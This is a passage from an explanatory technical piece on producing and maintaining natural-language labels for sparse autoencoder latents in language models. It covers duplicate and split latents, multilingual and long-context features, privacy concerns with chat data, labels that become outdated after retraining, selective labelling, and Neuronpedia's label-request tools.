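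Many of those labels would be repeats. When McDougall and colleagues combined dictionaries from several layers into one, latents from different layers often represented roughly the same concept. To avoid duplicates, they compared the decoder direction of each latent they picked with the encoder directions in later layers and skipped the closest matches.

The same comparison could reduce the cost of labelling. The explainer would label one latent from each group of close matches, and a scorer would test that label on the others. Any latent on which the label failed would get its own.

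### More specific latents

Feature splitting continues at this scale. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. The label "San Francisco" would be accurate enough for the single latent, but it would fit all eleven without distinguishing them. Labels for large dictionaries therefore need more detail.

Whether a concept has its own latent also depends on how rare it is. Templeton and colleagues counted how often the names of elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of latents that fire. With 12 million such latents, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens.

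McDougall and colleagues scored labels for four layers of Gemma 3 1B and found that latents that fire less often tend to be slightly more interpretable. The main difficulty with labelling rare latents is finding enough examples.

### Other languages and longer texts

In a large model, one latent often responds to the same concept in several languages. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. The bridge latent had the highest average activation in each language. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

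A label based on English text could name the right concept but omit that the latent also responds to it in other languages. The same label could be too broad for another latent, which might respond to a word only in English. Running translations of a few activating contexts through the subject model is a quick way to distinguish the two cases.

Latents that depend on long contexts are harder to explain. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent that fires on the names of functions that add numbers. If "bar" calls "foo", and "foo" performs addition, the latent fires on "bar", but it doesn't fire if "bar" calls a function that multiplies. A 32-token excerpt might include the name "bar" without either function's definition, and the explainer would have no way to find the pattern.

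Agents that write code or use tools produce transcripts of many thousands of tokens, so this problem is likely to be common in them. Choi and colleagues used excerpts of 95 tokens, 30 of which were the standard text at the start of a Llama conversation. One remedy is to give the explainer a short summary of the earlier transcript with each excerpt. The summary could leave out the detail that activates the latent, so a trial should compare these labels with labels generated from a few full transcripts.

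### Chats and private data

A latent can appear to mean one thing on web pages and another in conversation. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries without any chats in the format that Claude was trained to answer, yet several latents fired on a wide range of such chats. One of them activated on interviews and scripted dialogue in the training text. When the researchers set it to minus two times its maximum activation, Claude stopped behaving like an assistant and answered more like a person. The label "dialogue" would fit the web text but miss the latent's apparent role in the deployed model.

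Real conversations would show that role more clearly, but they contain private information. Sampling only a few excerpts per latent does little to protect privacy. A corpus of 10 million tokens has about 312,500 windows of 32 tokens, and a million latents with 40 contexts each need 40 million excerpts, so the explainer would receive each window 128 times on average.

If the explainer runs on another company's servers, labelling a dictionary amounts to sending that company most of the corpus. Public pages that show top-activating examples also expose the text. Removing the examples isn't always enough, because a label can also reveal the name of a customer or an unannounced product.

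It helps to run the explainer on the same machines as the subject model and to use conversations that contain no customer data. For their chat dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public datasets and had the Gemma models write the replies. Public prompts can still contain personal details, and they may not cover the ways a particular company's customers use the model.

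Chat formats also caused a problem for the scorer that Choi and colleagues trained. It uses the same tokenizer as the subject model, so any turn marker mentioned in a label was tokenized as a real one. They fixed this by adding four new tokens to stand for the special ones.

### Labels that expire

A label belongs to one latent in one dictionary. Retraining the dictionary from a different random initialization usually changes what latent 5,000 represents, so its old label will be wrong. Training the subject model further while keeping the same dictionary disrupts the labels less, but a latent may still start to fire on new kinds of text.

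Starting the new dictionary from the old one can preserve some of the labels. McDougall and colleagues did this for the chat versions of Gemma 3, fine-tuning the base model's dictionaries instead of training new ones. They did so partly to make the two versions directly comparable, and they cite earlier work in which most latents didn't need to be replaced. The base model's labels can then serve as first drafts for the chat model. Scoring them on chat text would show which ones need rewriting.

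When the new dictionary has no such connection to the old one, the old labels can still be candidates for the new latents. A program runs both dictionaries on the same text, pairs latents whose activations correlate strongly, and copies the old label across if it passes a test on the new latent. This only works if both models can process the same text and their tokens line up. Each label should have a record of the subject model, dictionary, corpus and explainer used to produce it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it is out of date.

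### Labelling only what is needed

Most studies look at a small part of a model's behaviour, and most latents in a large dictionary are not involved in it, so it is often enough to label the latents that are unusually active on the text under study. A simple way to find them is to compute each latent's average activation on that text, subtract its average on a comparison set, and take the latents with the largest differences.

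Templeton and colleagues used a similar filter to study how Claude represents itself. They asked it questions about itself, listed the most active latents, and removed any that also fired on a similar question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for robots, consciousness and ghosts. Without this filter, latents for questions and dialogue would probably have filled much of the list.

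Attribution graphs further narrow the set of latents to label, because a latent can be active without affecting the answer. McDougall and colleagues explain that the method finds the latents that fire on a prompt, then removes those that have little effect on a particular predicted token. Few enough remain to label, even when the dictionary contains millions. The labels should still be based on examples from a broad corpus, since one prompt can't show what else activates a latent.

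Selective labelling makes a dictionary harder to search. Neuronpedia lets visitors search for latents by the meaning of their explanations, but this search can't find latents that have no explanation. Visitors can also enter a piece of text, which Neuronpedia runs through the model to list the latents that activate most strongly. This second search works without labels, so users need it more when a dictionary is only partly labelled.

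### Labelling on request

Neuronpedia's users can also request a new label for any latent through the site, its API or a software library. Each label shows who requested it, which model wrote it and the type of prompt used.

On Neuronpedia, a latent in layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B has both a bulk label and one that a user requested later. The bulk label, by GPT-4o mini, is "sentences that explain the purpose of a document". The requested label, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet using a prompt type named after EleutherAI, is 29 words long. It describes text that introduces or guides readers through information, often before educational content or between sections of technical documents.

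The newer label is broader but not obviously better. "The next chapter covers installation" fits Claude's description but not GPT-4o mini's, so running a few such sentences through the model would help decide between them. Labels that users request need this check as much as those generated in bulk, especially when a user asks for a replacement because the existing label doesn't fit a theory.

### A cheap pass before a costly one

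After a cheap first pass, latents whose labels scored poorly are worth relabelling. A latent that someone plans to use in a monitor, a steering experiment or a system card also deserves a careful label, even if its first one scored well.

*gemma4 sae dataset* is much more selective. It includes SAEs for all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, with 43,008 latents each, but labels for only 50 latents per layer. Claude and GPT-4o independently labelled these 3,000 latents, about 0.1% of the total, and the labels were tested on examples that neither model had seen. Labelling each latent twice and testing both labels is practical at that scale, but results for chosen latents don't show how well the rest could be explained.

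Some dictionaries have a natural order to follow when only some of their latents will be labelled. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training, in which the first part of a dictionary has to reconstruct the activations reasonably well without the rest. This tends to put the most generally useful latents at low index numbers. Labelling the first few thousand latents of each dictionary should therefore cover more of the model's ordinary activity than labelling the same number at random, but it would miss the rare, specific latents that are often the reason for training a large dictionary.

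*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), like *SAEExplainer*, doesn't use contexts. It trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to write labels from decoder directions alone. The model's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's example-based ones for 56% of latents in a strictly filtered test set, compared with about 1% before training. Agreement with the older method doesn't show which method is more accurate. But in one selected case, where the latent's strongest activations were consistently on the word "forever", the new label was "forever" and the example-based one was "lasting, enduring, eternal states".
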